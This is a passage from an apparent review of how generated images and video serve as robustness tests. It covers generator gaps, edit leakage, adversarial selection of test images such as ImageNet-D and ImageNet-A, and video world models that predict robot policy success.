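| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The same network trained on an equal number of photographs scored 73.0% on photographs. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than 2.1, so the decline isn't perfectly steady, but training on images from the newest generator in the table gave the highest score on that generator's own images and the lowest on photographs.

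Each network in these figures had trained on images from the generator that supplied its test, so part of its high score comes from familiarity. The figures don't directly show how an ordinary classifier would score on a generated test. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which is more relevant to testing. They tested a classifier trained on photographs on the generated images and found such images increasingly easy for it. A test made with a recent generator and short prompts is therefore likely to overstate accuracy and understate the drop.

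To find out why, they compared the generated and real images in the feature space of a CLIP model, using two measures. Density counts how many generated images fall close to real ones, and coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby. Many of the generators that made poor training data had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered around a few kinds of photograph and missed the rest. In samples from the newer generators, the object was often clearly visible in the centre, against a plain or blurred background.

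Generated images also have flaws in their fine texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture, and others that could use only the fine detail in patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The accuracy gap between training on generated and real images was much smaller for the depth maps. Part of the damage comes from the autoencoder, which compresses pictures for the generator and expands them again. Training on real photographs that had been passed through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder lowered accuracy on photographs from 73.0% to 70.5%, and from 51.6% to 37.6% for classifiers that saw only fine detail.

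This damage probably makes the generator gap differ between models that rely on texture and models that rely on shape. Comparing each model's accuracy on shifted images with its accuracy on base images removes that difference when the background changes. It works less well when the material or texture changes, because the test then depends on the kind of detail that generators reproduce worst.

### Easy to tell apart, but with correlated errors

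A test made from generated images may still be useful even if a computer can reliably tell those images from photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, from October 2026, examines this with pictures of big cats and bears. A vision-language model captioned 10,400 photographs, and four current generators made new images from the captions, so the content roughly matched. A detector still separated the real from the generated images almost perfectly for every generator.

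To show how badly a generated test could fail in principle, the researchers then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. In the most extreme case, it misclassified 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of photographs. No test using only generated images could have revealed its failure on photographs, however many images the test contained.

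The researchers trained 90 networks from 14 families in the ordinary way on each generator's images. Error on generated test images was strongly related to error on photographs, with the highest $r^2$, 0.92, for Qwen-Image. The detector may use faint traces that have little effect on whether a network recognises a bear, so easy detection doesn't show that the differences between generated images and photographs matter for the task.

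The paper also proves a guarantee for models whose output changes slowly from one image to the next. Let $f(x)$ be the log-odds that a model assigns to one of two classes, $f^*(x)$ the true log-odds, and $L_f$ and $L^*$ the fastest rates at which they can change. If the model classifies a generated image $x$ correctly, it must also make the best possible prediction for every image within the distance

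$$r(x) = \min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\; \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

The model's error on photographs is then at most the lowest achievable error plus the share of photographs outside all these zones. This bound explains why a generated test can work even when generated images and photographs do not overlap, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows $f^*$ for real photographs.

The correlation is limited evidence for attribute tests, for two reasons. All 90 networks were trained on generated images, while evaluators mostly want to test models trained on photographs. The networks also ranged from simple designs to vision transformers, so differences in general accuracy could explain much of the correlation.

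Qwen-Image had the strongest correlation here, but it was the worst source of training data in the table above. The most likely reason is that the October study used a separate caption for each photograph, while the results in the table used only class names. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues switched to detailed captions, Qwen-Image was among the generators that did well. The tasks also differ, since eight kinds of animal are much easier to cover than 200 classes. The prompts as well as the generator therefore affect how typical a test's images are.

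### When changing one attribute changes others

Adding "metal" to a prompt for a chair can also change the chair's shape or move it from a kitchen to an office. Base images don't reveal these confounding shifts, which appear only when the prompt mentions metal.

Editing a photograph limits the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that common editing methods disturb areas outside the edited object or create artifacts along its edges, which they call "edits leakage". Changing an object's colour, for instance, slightly alters its surroundings. This is especially harmful in segmentation, where small changes anywhere in the picture can affect the result.

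Their own method uses a mask $M$, which equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. It first works backwards from the photograph to noise that would reproduce it, then removes the noise again under the new prompt. At each step, it concentrates the influence of the edited word inside the mask. It then restores the original picture everywhere else:

$$z_t^* \leftarrow M \odot z_t^* + (1-M)\odot z_t$$

Here $z_t^*$ and $z_t$ are the generator's compressed representations of the edited and unedited pictures at step $t$. A ControlNet also keeps the object's outline consistent with the original labels.

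As a control, Yin and colleagues passed the photographs through the same process without changing any attribute. The table shows the average segmentation scores of 13 models on their two benchmarks, made from the Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff photograph collections.

| Images | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Reconstructed, no change | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| Colour changed | 80.5 | 41.9 |
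| Weather changed | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Style changed | 76.2 | 35.6 |
| Material changed | 60.0 | 39.2 |

The generator gap is only about 1 point, and Yin and colleagues reasonably call it negligible next to the effects of the edits. But the reconstructions used as a control have no edited word, so they do not measure leakage, where an edited word changes more than the intended attribute. The mask prevents most leakage outside the object. Inside the mask, changing a horse's material to stone can also change its colour, shine and surface detail, and arguably turns it into a statue.

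Changing the material lowers the score by 23 points on Pascal-EA, far more than any other edit, but by 5 points on COCO-EA, where weather and style edits both lower it more. One possible reason is that the COCO-EA score also covers background classes such as grass and sky, which the material edits don't change. That can't be the whole explanation, because colour edits are also confined to objects, and they lower the score by a slightly larger percentage on COCO-EA (4.5%) than on Pascal-EA (3.3%). The effect of material evidently depends on which objects and materials a test combines, so neither figure measures sensitivity to material in general.

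Leakage is harder to prevent when the generator makes the whole picture. Dünkel and colleagues show that adding a phrase like "in snow" to a prompt can rearrange the scene even if the random starting noise stays the same, so they used adjustable sliders instead. They still caution that we can't always attribute a failure to the intended shift alone. In their cartoon images, many failures appeared suddenly at a severity of 1.5. They suggest that the networks may have begun to answer "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's classes. If so, part of the measured drop comes from defensible answers that the test counts as errors.

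The plate experiment suggests a way to check for leakage. If prompts for metal chairs also tend to produce offices, an evaluator can generate metal and wooden chairs in both offices and kitchens. Comparing the four combinations would separate the effect of material from the effect of room, just as the empty plates separated the effect of food from that of grass. This check works only for side effects that someone has noticed.

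### Do better generators reduce these errors?

Newer generators follow prompts more closely, which should mean fewer missing objects and attributes. But they tend to produce less variety when the prompt leaves a detail open, which makes base images more typical. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured both tendencies for 30 everyday objects, such as tables and birds.

A vision-language model estimated how likely the object in each image was to have a given attribute, such as "wooden". The score $S$ for an attribute is its average estimate minus the average for the alternatives, such as glass and metal. For prompts that named no attribute, Teotia and colleagues calculated 1 minus the average absolute value of $S$, so a value near 1 means the generator produces the attributes about equally often. For prompts that named one, they averaged $S$ for the requested attribute, so a higher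 value means the generator produces that attribute more reliably.

| Generator | Parameters (billions) | Variety without a request | Success with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int, a proprietary model | 1.9 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The two larger generators produce requested shifts more reliably, but their images vary less when no shift is requested. The differences in variety are small, and size may not be the cause, because the four generators also differ in design and training data. Changing the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, allows a cleaner comparison within a single generator. Raising it from 2.0 to 7.5 in Flow-Int increased success from 0.261 to 0.315 and reduced variety from 0.839 to 0.802. Dünkel and colleagues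 used 7.5 for *CNS-Bench*, so the setting that helps a requested shift appear may also have made their base images more typical.

When the prompt didn't specify an attribute, all four generators mostly drew wooden tables, passenger planes and perched birds. A drop measured on glass tables would therefore be relative to mostly wooden ones, whereas photographs show a more varied mix of tables. This bias comes largely from the training data. For a version of Flow-Int trained on a known set of captioned images, attribute scores in the generated and training images had a correlation of 0.85. Flying birds were an exception, since they were fairly common in the training images but rare in the generated ones.

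Image generators don't always produce the requested attribute. All four put pillows on beds when the prompt specified none, most mixed up open and closed objects, and FLUX.1-dev had trouble drawing a boat on land. If 30% of the images in a shifted set lack the attribute and are no harder than the base images, the measured drop will be 30% too small.

Later generators still lack variety. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, note that current generators often produce similar images despite their better quality, and developed a way for people to judge variety one property at a time, such as the colour of apples. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) describes the same problem in recent transformer-based generators, whose images for a fixed prompt often have similar compositions. Its proposed method, DAVE,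 changes the generator's internal representations and produces more varied images with little extra computation.

A newer generator can therefore make some parts of the measured drop more accurate and others less accurate. This fits the street-scene results, where SDXL was a better predictor than Stable Diffusion 1.5 in only some conditions.

More detailed prompts can recover some of the lost variety. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced class names with two- or three-sentence captions of real photographs, coverage rose considerably, although fine texture hardly improved. They considered such captions impractical for training sets made without photographs, but a test builder usually has ordinary photographs and lacks only the shifted ones. Loiseau and colleagues were in this position with their street scenes.

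## What happens when models decide which images stay in the test?

Many test builders use models to choose among the images they generate, and this selection can change scores more than the attribute being tested does. Some builders keep the images that models get wrong, which lowers accuracy. Others use a model to discard images that don't show the intended object. That tends to raise accuracy, because the model also discards valid images that are hard to recognise.

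### Keeping the images that models get wrong

ImageNet-D is the clearest example of the first approach. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and kept only those that four surrogate models (models that help decide what a test contains) all got wrong. Three were versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, the same design at a higher resolution, and one based on ResNet-50), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. Graduate students and then paid workers checked that the remaining pictures showed the right object, or at least something that could be used as that object.

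Before this selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled 94% to 96% of the generated pictures correctly, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet's photographs and 66.91% of ObjectNet's. Part of the gap may come from how many labels CLIP could choose from, which the paper doesn't state. The ImageNet score matches what other researchers measured with all 1,000 labels, but the generated pictures cover only 113 classes. Having fewer labels can help a lot. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that a ResNet-50 got 6.9% of photographs wrong, with low confidence, in ten different crops when it had 1,000 labels to choose from, and 2.3% when it had 200.

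After the selection, the four surrogates score 0% by construction, and three other CLIP models score about 22%. The selection also changed which attribute looked hardest:

| Attribute | CLIP ViT-L/14 before selection (%) | Average of three other CLIP models after selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95.79 | 20.3 |
| Texture | 94.02 | 25.8 |
| Material | 93.75 | 28.5 |

Unusual backgrounds caused the fewest errors in the full pool but had the lowest scores in the finished test. The comparison isn't exact, because the two columns come from different CLIP models and the human checks came in between. Still, a developer who read only the final scores would probably work on backgrounds first, although materials caused more errors in the full pool.

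### What the final score measures

On a test of this kind, a new model's accuracy is

$$A_{\text{selected}} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{new model wrong and all surrogates wrong})}{P(\text{all surrogates wrong})}$$

A new model's score on the selected images depends on how many of the surrogates' shared errors it repeats. Suppose all the surrogates fail on 300 of 10,000 generated images, and only those 300 stay in the test. Model A fails on 500 of the 10,000, including 240 of the 300, and model B fails on 1,000, including 150 of the 300. Model A is more accurate on the full pool, at 95% against 90%, but scores 20% on the selected images while B scores 50%.

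A low score doesn't even require a shift. Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, with these results:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet after selection (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

The ImageNet-D paper presents this result as evidence that generated images expose new models' failures about as well as photographs do. The result is also a control for the selection, which alone lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 57 points, more than the 46-point drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-D. That drop therefore can't be read as the effect of unusual backgrounds, textures and materials.

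Some of the 57 points come from wrong labels, since a model that recognises the object in a mislabelled photograph is marked wrong. Guo applied a four-model rule like ImageNet-D's to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled twice. The rule kept 10.8% of them, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. If CLIP ViT-B/16 got every mislabelled photograph in the kept set wrong, its accuracy on the rest of that set would be about 19%, close to its 22% on ImageNet-D.

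Stricter selection makes the problem worse. Guo found that 61% of the photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong were mislabeled. The equivalent in a generated test is a picture in which the generator failed to draw the object, so human checking matters most when selection is strict. Checking can work. The makers of ImageNet-A picked clear photographs by hand, and one annotator found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample from it, no more than in ImageNet itself. But checking labels removes only the bad pictures, and the rest are still a sample of the surrogates' errors.

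### Why the ImageNet-A curve bends

A simple model reproduces the sharp bend that Taori and colleagues found in ImageNet-A scores at ResNet-50's accuracy. Suppose one can line up all the images from easy to hard, and a model with accuracy $a$ on the full pool gets exactly the easiest share $a$ right. If a surrogate with accuracy $s$ selects the images, then

$$A_{\text{selected}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \le s \\[4pt] \dfrac{a-s}{1-s} & \text{if } a > s \end{cases}$$

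Above the bend, each point gained on the full pool adds $1/(1-s)$ points on the selected images, which is 8 points for a surrogate with 87.5% accuracy and 20 points for one with 95%. Differences below the surrogate's accuracy don't show up on the selected images.

Scores on such a test can therefore rise quickly without any progress specific to the shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a language test of common-sense reasoning that was filtered in this way. When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

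Real models don't line up so neatly, and the surrogate's own design does worse than the simple model predicts. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested several networks on ImageNet-A and on sets that no model had filtered:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 1.75 | 21.10 | 14.23 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45 | 1.37 | 32.14 | 27.59 |
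| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 0.21 | 35.39 | 36.18 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 9.64 | 41.29 | 30.89 |

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 tie on ImageNet, but ResNet-50 is 5 points ahead on ObjectNet and 9 points behind on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 also scores below AlexNet on ImageNet-A, although it gets more than twice as many ObjectNet photographs right. Enlarging the ImageNet-A photographs and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from almost zero to 14.58%, so some of its failures depended on framing.

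### The penalty for related models

The largest study of this penalty, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), used 18 language models in turn to filter four test sets. When the filter and the tested model started from the same pretrained network, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between 35% and 45% on two of the sets, where guessing would give about 33%, so a few examples could change a model's rank. Stronger filters also kept more examples that human annotators had disagreed on.

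Phang and colleagues suggest that a varied group of filtering models might spread the penalty more evenly. ImageNet-D uses four surrogates, but three are CLIP models. The size of any penalty on ImageNet-D is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues published scores on the full pool only for ViT-L/14. The final scores are only weak, mixed evidence that models related to the surrogates are penalized. CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller relative of two surrogates, loses its large ObjectNet lead over CLIP RN101. But RN101 is related to a third surrogate, and ResNet152 scores highest among the ordinary classifiers, at 14.40%, even though a ResNet-50 helped choose the images.

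Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 zoomed and shifted versions. Guo tested 22 models that, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text. On the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet, their effective robustness was −12.5 points, or −8.4 with corrected labels. Wrong labels explain about a third of the shortfall. The models' similarity to CLIP ViT-L/14 could explain much of the rest, though Guo did not test this.

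### The case for selecting hard images

Selection is reasonable because a test on which every model scores 95% is little use for comparing them. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) also argues that scores on ordinary test sets overstate progress, because models can solve many of the examples through accidental patterns. Filtering out such examples lowered the best ImageNet result by 20 points.

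Zhang and colleagues defend the selection mainly by arguing that the failures transfer to models that took no part in it. They built versions of the test with one to eight surrogates and tried each on CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Accuracy fell as they added surrogates, though more slowly after the fourth. If a new model's errors were unrelated to those of the surrogates, it would score as well on the selected pictures as on the full pool. The pictures must therefore be hard for models other than the four surrogates.

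The transfer of failures to LLaVA is weaker evidence than it seems, because LLaVA's image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the surrogates. The two-option questions used for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also make wrong answers more likely, because ViT-L/14 supplied the wrong option and had ranked some wrong label above the right one for every ImageNet-D picture.

Their second argument is that training methods that help on ImageNet-C don't help on ImageNet-D. All the networks in this comparison are ResNet-50s:

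| Training method | Corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy on ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| Stylized images | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| ANT, which adds noise | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| AugMix | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| DeepAugment | 70.31 | 9.37 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C does not accurately represent real robustness in their setting. But neither ImageNet-C nor ImageNet-D uses unaltered photographs, so the table shows only that the two tests disagree. The earlier results on photographs, for networks trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, suggest that the better test depends on the kind of shift. These networks lacked effective robustness on ObjectNet, so ImageNet-C is the misleading test for changes of background, which account for 78% of ImageNet-D's pictures. But ImageNet-C, unlike ImageNet-D, would have predicted the networks' gains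 on ImageNet-R.

The selection may also have hidden some gains. CLIP is much stronger than ResNet-50 on unusual pictures, so it probably recognised many of the pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, and those are no longer in the test. Better accuracy on them would not change the ImageNet-D score. Running the five networks on the full pool would show whether this happened.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that accuracy on ImageNet-D only weakly predicts accuracy on ObjectNet. Zhang and colleagues further trained one copy of a ResNet-18 on 111,098 generated images that the surrogate models had classified correctly, and another copy on the same number of additional ImageNet photographs.

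| Added training images | ImageNet-D (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 10.40 | 24.78 |
| Generated pictures | 27.86 | 26.12 |

The generated pictures gave a 17-point advantage on ImageNet-D but only a 1.3-point advantage on ObjectNet. Most of the ImageNet-D advantage probably came from familiarity with the generator's images.

### Removing images that don't show the object

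Filters of the second kind are useful because a strong slider setting can destroy the object, as in CNS-Bench. Dünkel and colleagues collected about 18,000 pictures with added snow or cartoon style to measure how often this happens. The share of pictures that no longer clearly showed their class rose from 2% at severity 1 to 29% at severity 2.5. Without a filter, these pictures would make the measured accuracy drop grow too fast with severity.

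The usual filter uses CLIP to score how well a picture matches its class name and discards poor matches. On the labelled pictures, it removed 90% of those that did not show the class, but also 36% of the valid ones. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter that also compares the shifted picture with its unshifted version, using CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. It discards a picture if it fails at least two of four checks. This filter removed 88% of the wrong pictures and only 12% of the valid ones.

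The two filters' published accuracies imply that only a few percent of the labelled pictures were entirely wrong. If 40 in 1,000 were wrong, the CLIP filter would keep 4 of them and 614 valid pictures, while the newer filter would keep 5 and 845. Both filtered sets would be more than 99% valid, so checking them for wrong pictures wouldn't show which filter had discarded more valid ones.

Those discarded pictures tend to be hard to classify, so removing them makes the measured drop in accuracy smaller. Heavy snow that hides most of a fox lowers the picture's match with the word "fox" and makes the fox harder to classify. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of unshifted pictures right and 750 of 1,000 valid snowy ones, a drop of 15 points. If a filter discards 130 of the 250 pictures the classifier got wrong and 230 of the 750 it got right, accuracy on the remaining 640 is 81%, and the drop shrinks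 to 9 points. Dünkel and colleagues found this effect with a ResNet-50. Its accuracy dropped less on the CLIP-filtered pictures than on the labelled ones, while their own filter gave a drop close to the labelled one.

The labelled set is not fully neutral, because people judged only about 2,700 difficult pictures. The rest counted as valid because DINOv2 and at least one of three ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-50, classified them correctly, and because they matched the class name well enough. The researchers had already removed series whose unshifted picture was misclassified or matched its class poorly.

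The finished benchmark is even more selective. It contains 192,168 of the 420,000 generated images, or 46%. A series is included only if all its versions pass, so every severity has the same number of images. This makes the severities comparable, but it favours objects that remain recognisable under the strongest shift.

Filtering can also favour models related to those used as the filter. On CNS-Bench, the ten models that lost the least accuracy, relative to AlexNet's loss, all belong to the CLIP or DINOv2 families. Their lead may be genuine, since they trained on far more data than most of the other models, or it may reflect the filter, which kept images whose class CLIP and DINOv2 could still recognise. ImageNet-D instead kept images that CLIP got wrong. The same CLIP model could therefore look robust on CNS-Bench and fragile on ImageNet-D without any change in how well it handles real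 photographs.

### What to report

Test builders should publish every model's accuracy before and after selection, using the same list of possible answers both times. They should name the surrogates and filters, mark related models in the rankings, and report the share of images kept for each attribute and severity. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the models used to filter it. Guo recommends running the selection on a relabelled set of photographs to see how many mislabelled images it selects. Builders can check a quality filter similarly, by having people judge a random sample of images before filtering and reporting how many valid ones the filter removes.

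Publishing a sample of the rejected images would also let other researchers estimate a new model's accuracy on the full pool. If a share $f$ of the valid images survived the selection, that accuracy is

$$A_{\text{pool}} = f\,A_{\text{kept}} + (1-f)\,A_{\text{rejected}}$$

Suppose 3% of the images stay in the test. A model that is 22% accurate on those and 97% accurate on the rejected images would be 94.8% accurate on the full pool.

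## What do comparisons with systems in real use show?

Video models can now rank robot control programs in roughly the same order as trials on real robots, but they predict success rates and the effect of a particular change to the scene less reliably. The fullest evidence comes from robotics because few published studies compare results on generated attribute shifts with the records of deployed image classifiers.

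One obstacle is the labour of labelling, because a classifier's records contain images and predictions but usually no correct labels. Suppose a developer wants to know how much snow lowers the accuracy of a classifier that is right about 80% of the time. Estimating the drop with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 800 labelled images with snow and 800 without. If 1% of the images show snow, someone has to look through about 80,000 to find enough. The snowy images may also come from different places, cameras and times of day, so the measured drop would include the effects of those differences.

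Researchers can control a robot's table more easily than a road or a hospital. They can generate a picture of a changed table, run the robot's policy (its control program) in generated video, then arrange the real table to match and run the policy on the robot. These trials take place in a laboratory rather than in everyday use, but they measure whether a whole system completes its task.

### Edited tables and real ones

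The most direct comparison of this kind comes from Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras will show after a series of movements. The policy receives the predicted frames and outputs its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot completed the task.

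The first test used ordinary scenes and compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones.

For the attribute shifts, an image editor changed the picture from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo 2 generated matching views for the other three cameras. The edits were of four kinds:

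- a red, green or blue cloth as a new background
- a small soft toy, 3 to 4 inches long, as a distraction
- a large soft toy, 10 to 12 inches long, as a distraction
- an unfamiliar object to handle, such as a pink brush or a blue teacup, with the instruction changed to match.

The researchers then recreated the edited scenes as closely as they could with real cloths, toys and other objects, and ran five versions of the policy in both the edited and the real scenes. The study took more than 1,600 trials on the robot.

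For the version that did best on ordinary scenes, the video model predicted that the toys would affect success least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. Results from the robot trials largely matched these predictions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates and an MMRV, which measures the severity of ranking errors, of 0.06. With four conditions and one swapped pair, that MMRV would mean that the real success rates of the two swapped conditions differed by about 12 percentage points. The correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to nearly 1 if it covers just the four kinds of change.

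Ranking the five versions under each kind of change also worked, especially for backgrounds and distractions. It worked least well for unfamiliar objects, because every version usually failed with them, leaving little difference to detect. Small differences are also hard to detect in the trials on the real robot. If each version ran once on each of the 80 ordinary combinations, roughly 960 trials remain for the shifted scenes, or about 48 for each version and kind of change. With that many trials, two versions with true success rates of 10% and 15% would come out in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time. By contrast, the generated photographs in *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* were too easy.

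The videos also showed the reason for many of the failures with unfamiliar objects. When the policy was told to put the pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana. A developer could then collect more demonstrations with unusual objects, but would not know to do so from the success rate alone.

Choromanski and colleagues used the same system to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When they rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The researchers give examples but no rate, so the results don't show how many predicted dangers would be false alarms.

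### Predictions from a still picture

An earlier method needs no video, so it is more like the image tests used elsewhere in this subject. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited photographs taken at the start of a robot's task and estimated from each edited photograph whether the robot's policy would fail.

Their method measures how unfamiliar a picture looks to the policy. The policy converts every image into a list of numbers, and the method compares that list with the lists for ordinary training images. If the average distance to the nearest ones is above a threshold, the picture counts as an anomaly. The predicted success rate for a condition $f$ is

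$$\hat R_f = 1 - \alpha_f$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited pictures that count as anomalies. The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gives the right answer for ordinary scenes. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is the distance that 35% of ordinary pictures exceed.

More than 500 trials on a robot tested the predictions, covering 12 changed conditions and two policies. On average, the predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. An error of 19 points would hide many moderate drops, but some of the real drops were far larger. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that table height would matter much more.

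The threshold comes from unedited photographs, so any editing traces that are unfamiliar to the policy add to the predicted drop. The prediction therefore mixes the effect of the attribute with the generator gap, as that term is used for classifiers. The formula also treats unfamiliarity as failure, although a policy may still work well on a strange-looking table.

The predictions were still good enough to guide data collection. Majumdar and colleagues gathered new training data in the three conditions where the policy was predicted to perform worst. Further training on this data made the policy two to seven times as successful in those conditions, and two to five times as successful in some conditions where they had collected no new data.

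### What a correlation of 0.98 can hide

Several studies from 2026 report very high correlations between robot policies' results in generated video and on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) compared six policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard of results on real robots, over the same 90 sessions. The predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.4 points on average. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies that were one success apart on real robots.

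With six policies, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.85 to 0.998. The correlation is strong even at the lower end, but the difference between this study and one that reports 0.90 may be due to chance.

The set-up matters more than the interval. The video model received the first camera image and the movements from the session, so the policy never had to react to a generated frame. This makes the outcome easier to predict, because the movements reveal a good deal about it. For example, if the gripper closes beside a cup, it has missed, regardless of how the video model draws the cup. The set-up also limits what the method can replace, because someone would have to run the policy on a new background and record its movements before testing it there this way.

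As with accuracy on images, averages can match even when different cases fail, so many verdicts on individual sessions could be wrong even with an error of 2.4 points.

In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test, one with recorded movements and one in which the policy reacted to the generated video. They trained their video model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, putting utensils in one bin and trash in another. They tested four policies on this task and three on a version with the two destinations swapped, which was not in the video model's training data.

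| Task | What moves the robot in the video | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Recorded movements | 0.959 | 0.018 |
| Familiar | The policy, reacting to the video | 0.984 | 0.022 |
| Swapped destinations | Recorded movements | 0.962 | 0.022 |
| Swapped destinations | The policy, reacting to the video | 0.870 | 0.171 |

On the familiar task, letting the policy react did not increase the ranking errors. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a policy can partly correct for errors in the video, as it would for a cup that had slipped. On the swapped task, the ranking errors became nearly eight times as large when the policy had to react. A generated attribute shift is more like the swapped task, because it is meant to test conditions outside the training data.

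Even the 0.870 is less impressive than it seems. Three policies are too few for a useful correlation, so the study scored each one on three criteria (choosing the right object and destination, lifting the object, and placing it) and treated the nine results as separate points. But every policy follows instructions more often than it places objects successfully. Based on the published success rates, a video model whose scores matched the difficulty of each criterion but were the same for all three policies would have a correlation of 0.74 on the swapped task and 0.79 on the familiar one. Even if the nine points are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the measured 0.870 is 0.49 to 0.97, which includes 0.74. Cosmos-Predict 2.5, an ordinary video model without the study's special training, reached 0.871 on the same test.

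The familiar task gives much better evidence, because 0.984 is far above 0.79. Tseng and colleagues also hid each video's source from the scorers, who therefore could not knowingly favour the generated ones.

### Errors that build up

Errors in a generated run can carry forward, unlike errors in a still image, because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next and the policy acts on what the frames show. If a cup drifts a centimetre in the video, the gripper may miss it, and the rest of the run will differ from what would have happened without the drift.

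Mistakes affect long runs most. Suppose a video model has a 98% chance of getting each segment right in every way that affects the outcome, and one mistake spoils the run. Then 67% of runs would still be free of such mistakes after 20 segments, and only 55% after 30. Full runs in *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 324,000 generated segments, were about 20 to 30 segments long. The calculation underestimates the share of successful runs where the policy can recover from a mistake, and overestimates it where one error makes the next more likely.

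Ma and colleagues measured the decline directly by having several video models generate 40-second continuations and comparing these with real recordings. The table reports the Fréchet Video Distance, the video version of the Fréchet Inception Distance, so lower is better.

| Video model | First 8 seconds | Last 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 174 | 444 |
| Wan 2.1 | 197 | 321 |
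| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 203 | 290 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 35 | 98 |

The memory keeps the opening frame and some later ones available, which gives the model a record of the scene. It made the video far better throughout, but the distance still nearly tripled. Stable Video Diffusion began with the second-lowest distance and ended with the highest, so a short clip would have been a poor way to choose a model.

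Some measures of a video's appearance can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues correlated automatic measures of video quality with people's judgements of whether the generated run reached the same outcome as the real one. Measures of visual fidelity, as a group, had a correlation of 0.78, but a measure of background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45. A model can score high on steadiness by producing a frozen picture that ignores the robot's movements.

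One remedy is to stop a run when the video no longer matches the policy's commands. Tseng and colleagues' model can also estimate the robot's movements from the frames it has just generated, and the run ends if this estimate differs too much from the commanded movements. Across both tasks, stopping runs this way raised the correlation from 0.871 to 0.929 and lowered the MMRV from 0.151 to 0.119.

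### When a model judges the result

A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but a person or a model has to watch a robot's run and judge whether it succeeded. In many studies a model does this, and its mistakes affect the measured drop in performance even if the video is perfect.

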